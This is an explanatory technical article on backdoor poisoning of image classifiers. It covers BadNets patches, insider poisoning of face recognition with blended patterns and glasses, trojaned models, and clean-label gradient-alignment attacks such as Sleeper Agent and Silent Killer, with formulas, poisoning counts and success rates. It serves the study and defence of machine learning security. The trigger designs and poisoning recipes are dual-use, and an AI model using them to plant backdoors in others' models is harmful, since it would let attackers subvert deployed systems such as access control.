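# Black-box and data-constrained backdoor attacks on machine learning models

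## Backdoor attacks and what the attacker may know or control

A backdoor attack makes a machine learning model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, so it passes its usual tests, which do not contain the trigger. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who types the attacker's password. A neural network usually has no separate piece of code to find, because the hidden behaviour is stored in the same weights that the model uses for its legitimate work.

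Attackers have an opportunity because large models need more data and computing power than most users have. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes three ways users give up control: they train on someone else's dataset, rent someone else's platform for training, or download a finished model. A dishonest data supplier can alter only the data, while a dishonest platform can also alter the training schedule. A dishonest model supplier can alter everything except what the user does with inputs after deployment. The platform and the model supplier can therefore also carry out any attack that requires altering only the data.

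Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

### The BadNets patch

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the simplest attack in *BadNets*. Their trigger for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together.

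In one version of the attack, Gu and colleagues made the network label triggered images of one digit as a particular other digit, and they tried all 90 pairs. Error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09 percent of triggered images. Another version shifted the label of every triggered digit up by one. It worked on more than 99 percent of triggered images, and the average error on ordinary digits (0.48 percent) was slightly lower than the honest network's (0.50 percent). A user who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject the model. The researchers also found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to only detect the trigger.

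The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. With each trigger, the network classified more than 90 percent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. The backdoor also partly survived when the model was reused for Swedish signs by retraining its last layers. The retrained network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6 percent of triggered ones, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 percent for a network that never had the backdoor.

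### How poisoning plants the backdoor

BadNets poisons the training data, meaning it adds or alters training examples. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) breaks the procedure into three steps.

The attacker first makes the poisoned set. Out of $N$ training examples the attacker picks a much smaller number $P$, inserts the trigger into each chosen image $x$ to get an altered image $x'$, and attaches the label $k$ of the target class, the class that triggered inputs are meant to receive. The victim then trains on the mixture, unaware of the poison. Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss $L$, a penalty for wrong answers, as small as possible:

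$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\text{clean }(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\ +\ \sum_{\text{poisoned }(x',k)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,k\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$ and $y$ is the correct label. The victim computes a single sum over all the examples, and only someone who knows which examples are poisoned can split it into two. In the last step, the victim deploys the model and the attacker gives it an input containing the trigger.

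CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this literature, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes. Suppose the attacker takes 500 of them, pastes a small square patch into each and relabels them all "airplane". If the altered images replace the originals, the victim trains on 49,500 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 1 percent. Li, Sun and colleagues use the same number in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

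A model that has learned the ten classes well but has not picked up on the patch will classify a patched frog as a frog, which adds to the poisoned sum. The poisoned images come from many classes and share little apart from the patch and the label, so training can easily reduce that sum by linking the patch to "airplane". The link barely affects the loss on clean images, which have no patch, so the attacker's two aims, normal behaviour and a reliable trigger, hardly conflict. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the surplus learning capacity of deep networks, though they also list the inner workings of backdoors among the field's open problems.

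Papers write the objective differently. The plain sum above, which follows the training rule in *BadNets*, counts every image equally, so the 500 poisoned images carry 1 percent of the weight. The formula in Li, Sun and colleagues' paper averages the clean and poisoned losses separately and adds the two averages. Taken literally, this would make each poisoned image count about a hundred times as much as a clean one, and a victim who cannot tell them apart could not train that way. The survey's general formula multiplies the poisoned average by an adjustable factor. To recover BadNets, the survey sets this factor to the ratio of poisoned to clean images, here 500/49,500 or about 0.0101, which makes every image count equally again.

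### Measuring success

An attack's result is measured by benign accuracy, which is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test images, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images on which the model does what the attacker wants. Li, Sun and colleagues leave images of the target class out of the attack success rate, since a model with no backdoor would assign them to that class anyway. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 are airplanes. If the target class is airplane, the attacker puts the patch on the other 9,000 images, and if the model labels 8,100 of them "airplane", the attack success rate is 90 percent.

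Attack success rate and benign accuracy mean little on their own. A model that labels every image "airplane" would have an attack success rate of 100 percent and a benign accuracy of 10 percent, and no one would deploy it. By contrast, when Li, Sun and colleagues planted a BadNets-style patch with 500 poisoned images, VGG-16, a standard network, kept a benign accuracy of 92 percent.

A higher poisoning rate means more work for the attacker and a greater risk of discovery. In the MNIST experiments, poisoning a larger share of the images made the trigger more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues reported success when poisoned images made up 10 percent of the training set. Later attacks poison a far smaller share.

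A person who inspected the 500 images in the example would find frogs and trucks labelled as airplanes. This is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the labels of the poisoned examples look wrong to a human. In a clean-label attack the labels look right, and the simplest way to achieve this is to alter only pictures that already belong to the target class. Hiding the trigger does not by itself make an attack clean-label, since a frog with an invisible trigger and the label "airplane" is still visibly mislabelled. Li, Jiang and colleagues note that clean-label attacks tend to be less effective. The model can learn to label a picture of an airplane correctly from the airplane itself, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the training error.

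Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has, and finding one usually takes computation using that model or a similar one. A backdoor attacker interferes with how the model is made and can choose the trigger in advance.

### Four questions about the attacker

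How alarming an attack is depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. At least four things about an attacker can vary separately, but descriptions often rank attackers on a single scale from strong to weak, which hides this.

An attacker who has the victim model's architecture and weights can calculate how each change to the pixels shifts the output and design a trigger accordingly. Without them, the attacker has to use a trigger that most networks will learn, such as a patch, or develop one on a substitute model that they train or download.

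An attacker may know the training procedure, including the optimisation method, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Some attackers also control it. In a few of their MNIST runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the learning rate and batch size before training would converge. A dishonest training service can make such changes, but someone who only supplies data cannot.

Attackers differ in how much of the training data they can read. An attacker who can see the data can train a good substitute model, or work out which examples would do the most damage if poisoned.

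An attacker's write access, the ability to add or change examples, limits the poisoning rate and the kinds of images that can carry the trigger. An attacker can have write access without read access, or the reverse. Anyone can study every image in a public dataset without being able to change the victim's copy, while a person who uploads pictures to a website that the victim will later crawl can add a few examples without seeing the rest.

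NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly separates the attacker's knowledge from their capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. On all four questions, the main attacker in *BadNets* is about as strong as possible. The user sends a description of the network and a training set to the trainer, who is the attacker and may change the data, the training procedure or the finished weights. The attacker lacks access only to the images that the user holds back for checking.

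### What "black-box" has meant

In computer security, a black box is a system whose internal workings an observer cannot see. This definition doesn't specify what must be hidden from the attacker in a backdoor attack, and researchers use the term in different ways.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face recognition systems. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, they use "black-box poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker does not know the model's architecture. Their attacker also sees none of the training data apart from the injected examples, which they list as a separate condition called "unawareness of training data". They contrast their setting with earlier "Trojan attacks" in which the attacker knows and controls the model.

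In their survey, Li, Jiang and colleagues call a backdoor attack white-box if the attacker has the training set and black-box if the attacker cannot access it. They draw this distinction because owners often withhold training data for privacy or copyright reasons, so an attack that does not need the data is more realistic. In their example of a black-box attack, however, the attacker has the victim's model.

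That example comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), in which the attacker downloads a published model, alters it and republishes it. The attacker has full access to the model but lacks its training data, and the three-phase method is designed to work without that data.

The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position, then picks a neuron in one of the network's inner layers that responds readily to that part of the image. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron fires strongly. In the paper's illustration, a logo-shaped trigger raises one neuron's value from 0.1 to 10. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked. Such a logo affects most neurons slightly and none strongly, so retraining has to increase many weights to get a response, which harms the network's normal behaviour.

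The attacker next creates substitute training data. For each person a face recognition model can identify, the attacker starts from an average of faces in an unrelated public dataset and adjusts the pixels until the model assigns high confidence to that person's label. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person, but it serves the same purpose in training as a real photograph. The attacker then retrains the later layers of the network on two copies of each image, a plain one with its proper label and one with the trigger and the target label. Training on the triggered copies ties the chosen neuron to the target, while training on the plain copies preserves what the model could already do.

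On a face recognition network with 38 layers and 2,622 possible identities, the attack reduced accuracy on the original data by 2.6 percentage points, and the trigger produced the target identity 95.5 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop without a graphics processor. Building the substitute images took about three and a half days, generating the trigger took 13 minutes, and retraining took less than four hours. By Chen and colleagues' definition, this attack is the opposite of black-box because the attacker must have the model.

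Other authors reserve "black-box" for attackers with almost no access. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test defences, places attackers on a spectrum. At the black-box end, the attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that someone photographs them for a training set. Everything between that and full access is "gray-box", and one of the review's examples is an attacker who poisons a subset of the training data without controlling the model or the training. Chen and colleagues call their attack black-box, but it would count as gray-box here, because they imagine an insider slipping a few dozen images into a company's dataset. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023), a survey of attacks on language models, defines the black-box setting as one where the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture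 or parameters but still has a small set of training data.

Two papers from 2026 still use "black-box" in very different ways. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies which examples are best to poison and describes its attack as "black-box, poison-only". The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, but can read the entire clean training set, which would rule out the "black-box" label under the survey's definition.

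*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) calls its attack "fully black-box" because the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, and cannot tamper with the training, look inside the model or watch other people use it. The attack exploits the fact that a classifier trained for one task often picks up information about others. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the best, searches for a way of altering images so that the classifier's ordinary answers separate two groups that the attacker cares about. A wrapper program then alters each new image in that way and translates the classifier's answer into one of the two groups. In one test, the attack made a digit classifier tell letters apart. In the other, it turned a commercial-grade filter for sexual content into a classifier of demographic groups in photographs of faces.

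The paper's result bears on how much others can get from a deployed model, but calling the method a backdoor is a stretch, because nobody plants anything and the paper itself says that its tool activates a behaviour already present. The new task cannot be more complex than the original one, and the paper mostly considers tasks with two possible answers. The method is closer to adversarial reprogramming, an existing technique that makes a trained model do a different job by altering its inputs. The paper distinguishes its method from that technique mainly by the attacker's lack of access to the model's internals.

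### Data-constrained attacks

Li, Sun and colleagues introduced the more recent term "data-constrained" for attackers who cannot access the complete training set. They objected that earlier work assumed the victim gets all the data from one source, which the attacker has poisoned. In practice, they argue, a victim may combine a small private dataset with data from several online sources, and the attacker may control only one of them. The attacker then chooses the examples to poison from an accessible set $D'$ instead of the full training set $D$. The accessible set may contain too few examples, too few classes or too few images from the right kind of source.

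This definition limits both reading and writing, and the limit on reading rules out many stronger techniques. For example, some attacks use a universal adversarial perturbation as their trigger, which is one small change to the pixels that pushes many different images towards the same wrong label. Computing it usually requires a clean model trained on the whole training set, which an attacker who has only $D'$ cannot build.

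The definition refers only to data. The paper's threat model adds that the attackers have no access to the victim's model or training details and know only the class labels in general terms. The paper's attacks are therefore both data-constrained and black-box in Chen and colleagues' sense, but an attacker with limited data can still know the model. For example, a hospital that contributes scans to a joint project may know exactly which network the project will train without seeing anyone else's scans.

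Set against the four questions, the attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Victim's model | Training procedure | Data the attacker reads | Data the attacker writes | Who uses "black-box" for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | known | controlled | all | any share | – |
| Chen and colleagues | unknown | out of reach | none | a few added examples | its authors |
| Liu and colleagues | fully accessible | attacker retrains the finished model | none | none of the original data | the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues |
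| Li, Sun and colleagues | unknown | unknown | part | a small share, from that part | – |
| Yang and colleagues | unknown | unknown | all | a small share | its authors |
| Cerreta and Costa | open to queries only | out of reach | none | none | its authors |

From here on, a black-box attack is one by someone who does not know the victim's model or training procedure, whatever their access to data. A data-constrained attack is one by someone who can reach only part of the victim's training data. The attack by Chen and colleagues is both. The one by Yang and colleagues is black-box but not data-constrained, because its attacker can choose which images to alter from the whole dataset, even though the budget allows very few. The example of the hospital with its scans would be data-constrained but not black-box, and the main BadNets attack is neither. Liu and colleagues' attack is not black-box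 either, and the question of how much of the victim's training data the attacker can poison does not arise because the attack bypasses that data.

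## Poisoning a face recognition system without seeing its model or data

The attack that Chen and colleagues described in 2017 assumes the attacker knows very little. In their main example, an office building has replaced employee badges with face recognition. Someone on the team that collects and labels the training photographs wants to enter rooms open only to a more senior colleague. This insider does not know which network the company will train and has not seen the other photographs, but can slip a few labelled images into the collection. If the attack works, the trained system will mistake the insider for the senior colleague.

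### The conditions and the test

The paper sets six conditions for the attack. The first two are that the insider does not know the network or the training data. The third is that the attack plants a backdoor, whereas most earlier poisoning research tried to lower a model's overall accuracy. The insider may add only about 5 to 50 images, although earlier work often assumed control of about 20 percent of the training set. The trigger should be hard for people to notice in the poisoned images, and it should also work as a physical object in front of a camera.

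Not every attack in the paper meets all six conditions. The attacker also keeps the considerable power to choose both the content and the label of each added image.

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 YouTube video frames showing the faces of 1,283 people. They divided the frames into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, to imitate an attacker who has never seen the victim's data. This setup still favors the attacker, whose pictures come from the same collection of videos and were cropped and aligned in the same way.

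Most of the tests used DeepID, a nine-layer network that the researchers trained from scratch. Its benign accuracy without poisoning was 97.83 percent. The rest used VGG-Face, the 38-layer network that Liu and colleagues also attacked. The researchers kept its first 37 layers, which others had trained on clean photographs of celebrities, and trained only a new final layer. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target label a probability above 85 percent.

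### One photograph as the trigger

In the simpler strategy, the trigger (which the paper calls a key) is a single photograph, such as a portrait of the attacker. The attacker makes a few copies and adds a random number between −5 and 5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A human can't tell the copies apart. The attacker then puts them into the training data under the target person's name.

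Five such copies were enough to make DeepID assign the target label to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies in all ten repetitions. Benign accuracy stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 percent.

The noise was meant to simulate differences between cameras, but it changes a picture much less than a new pose or new lighting would. The experiment shows that a network can memorise one picture and its near-copies under a false name, but not that the system would recognise the insider in a new photograph taken at the door. The researchers again reported 100 percent success with 50 photographs they had taken themselves, but each photograph served as its own trigger.

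### A pattern blended into the image

A pattern key works on any face that carries it, so it can serve many people. The attacker blends a pattern $k$ into an ordinary image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha \cdot k + (1-\alpha)\cdot x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pattern. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern, a ratio of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. Chen and colleagues tried a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty and a pattern of random coloured pixels. They blended each into photographs of various people and labelled all the results with the target's name.

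Attackers can use one ratio for the poisoned training images and a different one for the images they later submit to the finished system. A faint pattern is safer in training because someone may inspect the dataset. Attackers may have less reason to hide the pattern in the later images, and a stronger pattern works better. The table gives some of the results for DeepID.

| Pattern | Ratio in training | Poisoned images | Benign accuracy | Success at ratio 0.1 in use | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 |
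|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26% | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13% | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73% | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

With 115 poisoned images, the random pattern worked on barely half of the test images at the blend ratio used in training, but on 97 percent at a ratio of 0.5. It needed a higher ratio in training than Hello Kitty did, but it was still hard to notice at 0.2, where Hello Kitty showed up like a watermark. The researchers judged visibility themselves and did not test it with independent inspectors.

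Later researchers kept both the formula and the difference in strength. For example, an attack in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) uses a ratio of 0.15 in training and 0.2 in use. However, Li, Sun and colleagues found that blended triggers become much less successful as the number of poisoned images falls.

### Glasses as the trigger

Blending changes the whole image, which is hard for someone to do in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, leaving the rest of the photo unchanged. They tried black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses in several sizes. With medium-sized glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90 percent.

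Opaque glasses are easy to see in the training data, so the researchers combined the two methods. They blended the glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2, then showed them at full opacity when attacking the trained model, as if someone were wearing them. With 57 poisoned images, the attack using medium purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The paper's headline claim that around 50 examples are enough is based on this result.

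The reading glasses did much worse in this combined attack. The large version worked 7.25 percent of the time with 57 poisoned images, and the medium version worked 22.13 percent of the time with 115. With 577 images, every pair of glasses worked more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes. In all these tests, the wrong pair of glasses never produced the target label.

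### Tests with real glasses

Five friends of the researchers posed in real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. Each friend in turn played the attacker. The researchers poisoned the training data with the other four friends' 20 photographs and up to 180 faces digitally edited to add faint glasses, then tested the system on the attacker's five photographs. The training data therefore never included the attacker's face.

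The attack's success rate varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, it reached 100 percent for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below that for the other three even after 200. The reading glasses were less reliable. After 80 poisoned images, the success rate was at least 20 percent for everyone. The faint glasses also required a mixture of real and edited photographs in the training data. Opaque glasses did better and needed fewer examples, but the success rate for one friend in reading glasses was still only 40 percent after 200 poisoned images.

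Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these results mixed and ran a larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, stickers, a bandana and earrings. When poisoned images made up a quarter of the training data, sunglasses triggered the backdoor 94 to 100 percent of the time in three networks. Earrings worked only 69 percent of the time in VGG16, one of these networks, and also reduced its accuracy on clean images. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99 percent. They concluded that face recognition networks make little use of anything outside the face, so a trigger there is hard to learn.

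Reading glasses and sunglasses both sit over the eyes, so location cannot explain why reading glasses did worse in 2017. The earlier explanation based on area may still hold for them. Wenger and colleagues also found that digitally added sunglasses and bandanas could replace real ones in the training data, so the attacker would not need a photo session.

They put the necessary poisoning rate at 15 to 25 percent, over a thousand times the rate in the 2017 experiments, mostly because their dataset is much smaller. With about 430 clean training photographs, that rate requires roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones, which is not far from the numbers that Chen and colleagues used.

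A real trigger rarely appears exactly as it did in training. *Trembling triggers* (2020) measured the effect of such differences on a network that Liu and colleagues had backdoored with a small square. Hiding part of the square weakened the attack, and so did most ways of moving it. Making the square more opaque strengthened the attack.

### Face recognition since 2017

DeepID and VGG-Face, as tested here, choose a name from a fixed list of people who appear in the training data. Current systems usually turn each face into a list of numbers and compare it with the numbers stored when a user enrolled, so they can recognise people who were never in the training data. The 2017 attacker relied on the senior colleague's label, which may not exist in such a system's training set. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks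 designed for fixed lists perform poorly on these systems. The paper's own attack changes the training loss function, which someone who can only add images cannot do.

Poisoning alone can still work if an insider helps the attacker. In *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), the insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider. With 5 percent of the training images poisoned and mislabelled, the attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. Without the insider, attacks using triggers meant to match many ordinary users succeeded at most 15.2 percent of the time.

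Le Roux and colleagues also reused the 2017 glasses to backdoor an antispoofing network, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, not a printed photograph. When they tested two such networks, each on its own, every fake face with the glasses passed as live. The attack succeeded 52.5 percent of the time in one complete system, which also had to detect and match the face. The 2017 figures are for a single network on its own, so they probably overstate what the attack would achieve against a full modern system.

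### Why the attack needs no model

A poisoner can pick almost any pattern and rely on the victim's training to link it to the label. As with the BadNets patch, the poisoned images share little except the pattern and the label, so any network that can detect the pattern will tend to learn the link.

Networks tend to learn this link quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the training error fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for blended triggers it was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that learning sped up with a higher blend ratio or poisoning rate. However, the network learned the small BadNets patch more slowly than the clean images. The paper attributes this to random alterations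 of the training images, which are commonly used to improve accuracy but disrupt such a small trigger. Li, Koren and colleagues did not use these alterations.

Those poisoning rates were far higher than in the face experiments, where 57 images made up roughly 0.01 percent of the data. The victim's training procedure probably helped the attacker. Because some people had many more images than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person for every pass through the data. The poisoned share of the target's images therefore mattered, rather than the share of the whole dataset. People had fewer than 470 images on average, so 57 poisoned ones would make up about 11 percent of an average person's class. Even five would make up about 1 percent, and the network would see roughly one of them in each of its 450 passes.

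The same kinds of trigger worked on both networks, which supports the claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the architecture. The number of poisoned images required varied much more. On VGG-Face, the random pattern needed 11 images to reach 99.86 percent, while the faint purple sunglasses needed 1,154 to reach 95.12 percent, about 20 times as many as on DeepID. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can still choose a trigger but can't tell in advance how many poisoned images it will require.

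### The cost of wrong labels

These are dirty-label attacks, so about one in nine photographs under the target's name would show another person in an average class. An inspector who missed the faint pattern might blame careless labelling, but deleting the images or correcting their labels would still stop the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested two automatic checks, and neither found the poison. Counting the images under each name did not help, because the counts were very uneven even before the poisoning. Discarding the 5 percent of images whose pixels differed most from the average removed no poisoned ones. Poisoned images can be recognized by a face that does not match the name, but neither check compares the two.

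Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that checking labels can help expose poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted its image. The set contained 100 poisoned images with a BadNets-style patch. About 20 of these were among the 300 worst fits, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random selection of 300. Poisoning only correctly labelled images would avoid this detection, but adding the patch to images of the target class barely worked, so Turner and colleagues also had to alter the images themselves.

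## Making poisoned images on a substitute model

The 2017 face recognition attacks rely largely on false labels to teach the network the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so the network can learn the images without using the trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter the images in a more calculated way, which requires a model. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model can use a substitute and hope that the alterations transfer, meaning that they have the same effect on the victim's model.

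Turner and colleagues used a separate network to compute small changes that made each target-class image harder to recognise, then added their patch. The victim model had to rely more on the patch to predict the correct label. Another early method, the hidden trigger attack, kept the trigger out of the training data. It altered target-class images until a network's internal representation of them matched that of triggered images from another class.

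Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated both attacks under roughly their original conditions. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded in 86 percent of trials and the hidden trigger attack in 69 percent. The hidden trigger attack's success rate fell to 18 percent when the victim was ResNet-18, a more widely used network. They also ran a standardised test on CIFAR-10, limiting every pixel change to 8 on the 255-point scale and training the victims from scratch. In that test, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and the hidden trigger attack 2.7 percent. Matching one network's internal representation helps little if the victim trains a new network with a different representation.

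### Gradient alignment

A newer approach tries to steer the victim's training directly. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) introduced it as a way to make a network misclassify one particular test image, and *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to backdoors.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify dogs (the source class) correctly but to label them "cat" (the target class) when a small coloured patch appears in the picture. The attacker alters only pictures of cats, keeps their labels and changes no pixel by more than 16 out of 255. None of the altered pictures contains the patch.

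Ideally, the attacker would choose the alterations that cause a fully trained network to make the most mistakes on patched dogs. Finding them exactly would require computing how every altered pixel affects the final weights throughout training, which is not feasible for a deep network. With gradient alignment, the attacker pursues an easier goal, which is to make individual training steps move the weights toward those mistakes.

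At each step, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weights the opposite way. The attacker computes two such gradients on the substitute model. One is the gradient the attacker would like the victim to follow. It comes from $K$ dog pictures $x$ with the patch $p$ added and the target label $t$:

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+p),\,t\big)$$

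The other is the gradient that the poisoned cat pictures will actually produce. Each of the $M$ pictures $x_i$ has its own alteration $\delta_i$ and keeps its correct label, which is also $t$:

$$g_{\text{poison}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,t\big)$$

The attacker then adjusts the alterations to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$A = 1-\frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

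The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $A$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ on the poisoned cats changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{poison}}$. This changes the loss on patched dogs by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}$, so the loss falls when the angle is less than 90 degrees. The victim therefore learns to classify patched dogs as cats, even though the poisoned cats it trains on are correctly labelled.

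In a model with only two weights, the attacker's gradient might be (3, 4). If the poisoned images produce the gradient (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the angle between the gradients is 90 degrees and training on these images does not help the attacker. If the attacker adjusts the pixels until the images produce (4, 3), the dot product is 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 and $A$ falls to 0.04.

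### Sleeper Agent

In the attack by Souri and colleagues, the attacker first trains the substitute on clean data. The attacker then picks the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these influence training the most, and adjusts them over 250 steps. The substitute's weights would normally stay fixed during these steps, but the victim's will change as it trains on the poisoned images. The attacker therefore pauses four times to retrain the substitute on the current versions of the images.

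With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-18 as both substitute and victim, alignment alone had an attack success rate of 34 percent. Adding retraining raised this to 59 percent, choosing images by gradient instead raised it to 63 percent, and doing both raised it to 85 percent. Benign accuracy stayed at about 92 percent. The success rate is the share of patched images from one source class that the victim assigns to the target class, so it isn't directly comparable with figures for triggers meant to work on every class.

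When the attacker used a single substitute, the attack was much less successful if the victim had a different architecture. Poison made on ResNet-18 worked 29 percent of the time on MobileNetV2 and 32 percent of the time on VGG11. When the substitute had the same architecture as the victim, the figures were 73 and 75 percent. Transfer also depended on direction, since poison made on VGG11 worked 57 percent of the time on ResNet-18.

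Making the poisoned images on several substitute networks at once recovered part of the lost attack success. With four substitutes, none of which shared the victim's architecture, the attack success rate was 63 percent on ResNet-18, 55 percent on VGG11 and 42 percent on MobileNetV2. Alterations that work on several networks are presumably less likely to depend on features specific to one.

The attacker in these tests knew more than the threat model assumes. The threat model rules out access to the victim's architecture, weights or learning procedure, but the substitutes trained on the same dataset as the victims, with the same optimisation method and batch size, although for 40 passes through the data rather than 80. The results therefore mainly measure how much the attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

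### Silent Killer

The trigger in Sleeper Agent is an arbitrary patch that is easy to see. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) replaced it with a universal adversarial perturbation, which is much harder to see. Earlier attacks had used such perturbations as triggers but gave the poisoned images false labels, and they succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time on CIFAR-10.

In the simple clean-label version, the attacker uses a clean substitute model to compute a perturbation that makes the model classify source-class images as the target class, then adds it to some target-class training images without changing their labels. The researchers poisoned 1 percent of the training set, or 600 images on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. They limited the perturbation to 64 out of 255 on MNIST and 16 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

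On MNIST, this worked 79 percent of the time on average across all 90 pairs of digits, but much less often for some pairs. Only 25 percent of triggered 3s were classified as 1s, and only 27 percent of triggered 0s as 4s. The researchers suspect that some digits are so easy to learn from their shape that the network ignores the perturbation. An attacker could not tell in advance whether this would happen.

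Silent Killer adds gradient alignment to make the network use the trigger. The attacker starts by adding the perturbation to each poisoned image, then adjusts each image separately to bring the two gradients closer. In the following results, the substitute and the victim have the same architecture.

| Dataset and network | Simple version | With gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 78.72% | 97.03% |
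| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.43% | 90.65% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 96.30% | 98.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 94.11% | 98.52% |

Alignment made the attack work on MNIST but added only about five points on average on CIFAR-10, where the simple version was already strong. The choice of trigger made a bigger difference. In a separate test with visible patches, Lederer and colleagues applied the same basic alignment to an arbitrary patch and to one optimised on the substitute. The optimised patch was more successful by 46 points on average.

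Part of an optimised trigger's success may not come from the poisoning, because a universal perturbation can also fool a network trained on clean data. The researchers plot the trigger's effect on unpoisoned models, and subtracting this baseline helps show how much of the success comes from the poisoning.

The test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used only ten classes and a single pair, with sharks as the source and roosters as the target. With 185 poisoned images, the attack worked 76 percent of the time on a ResNet-18. This suggests that the method can work on larger photographs, but one pair is little evidence of how reliable it is.

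The tests across architectures used CIFAR-10 and 24 pairs of classes. Each row below is a substitute and each column a victim.

| Substitute | ResNet-18 | VGG11 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.65% | 81.60% | 90.92% |
| VGG11 | 76.97% | 98.51% | 95.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.44% | 77.53% | 98.52% |

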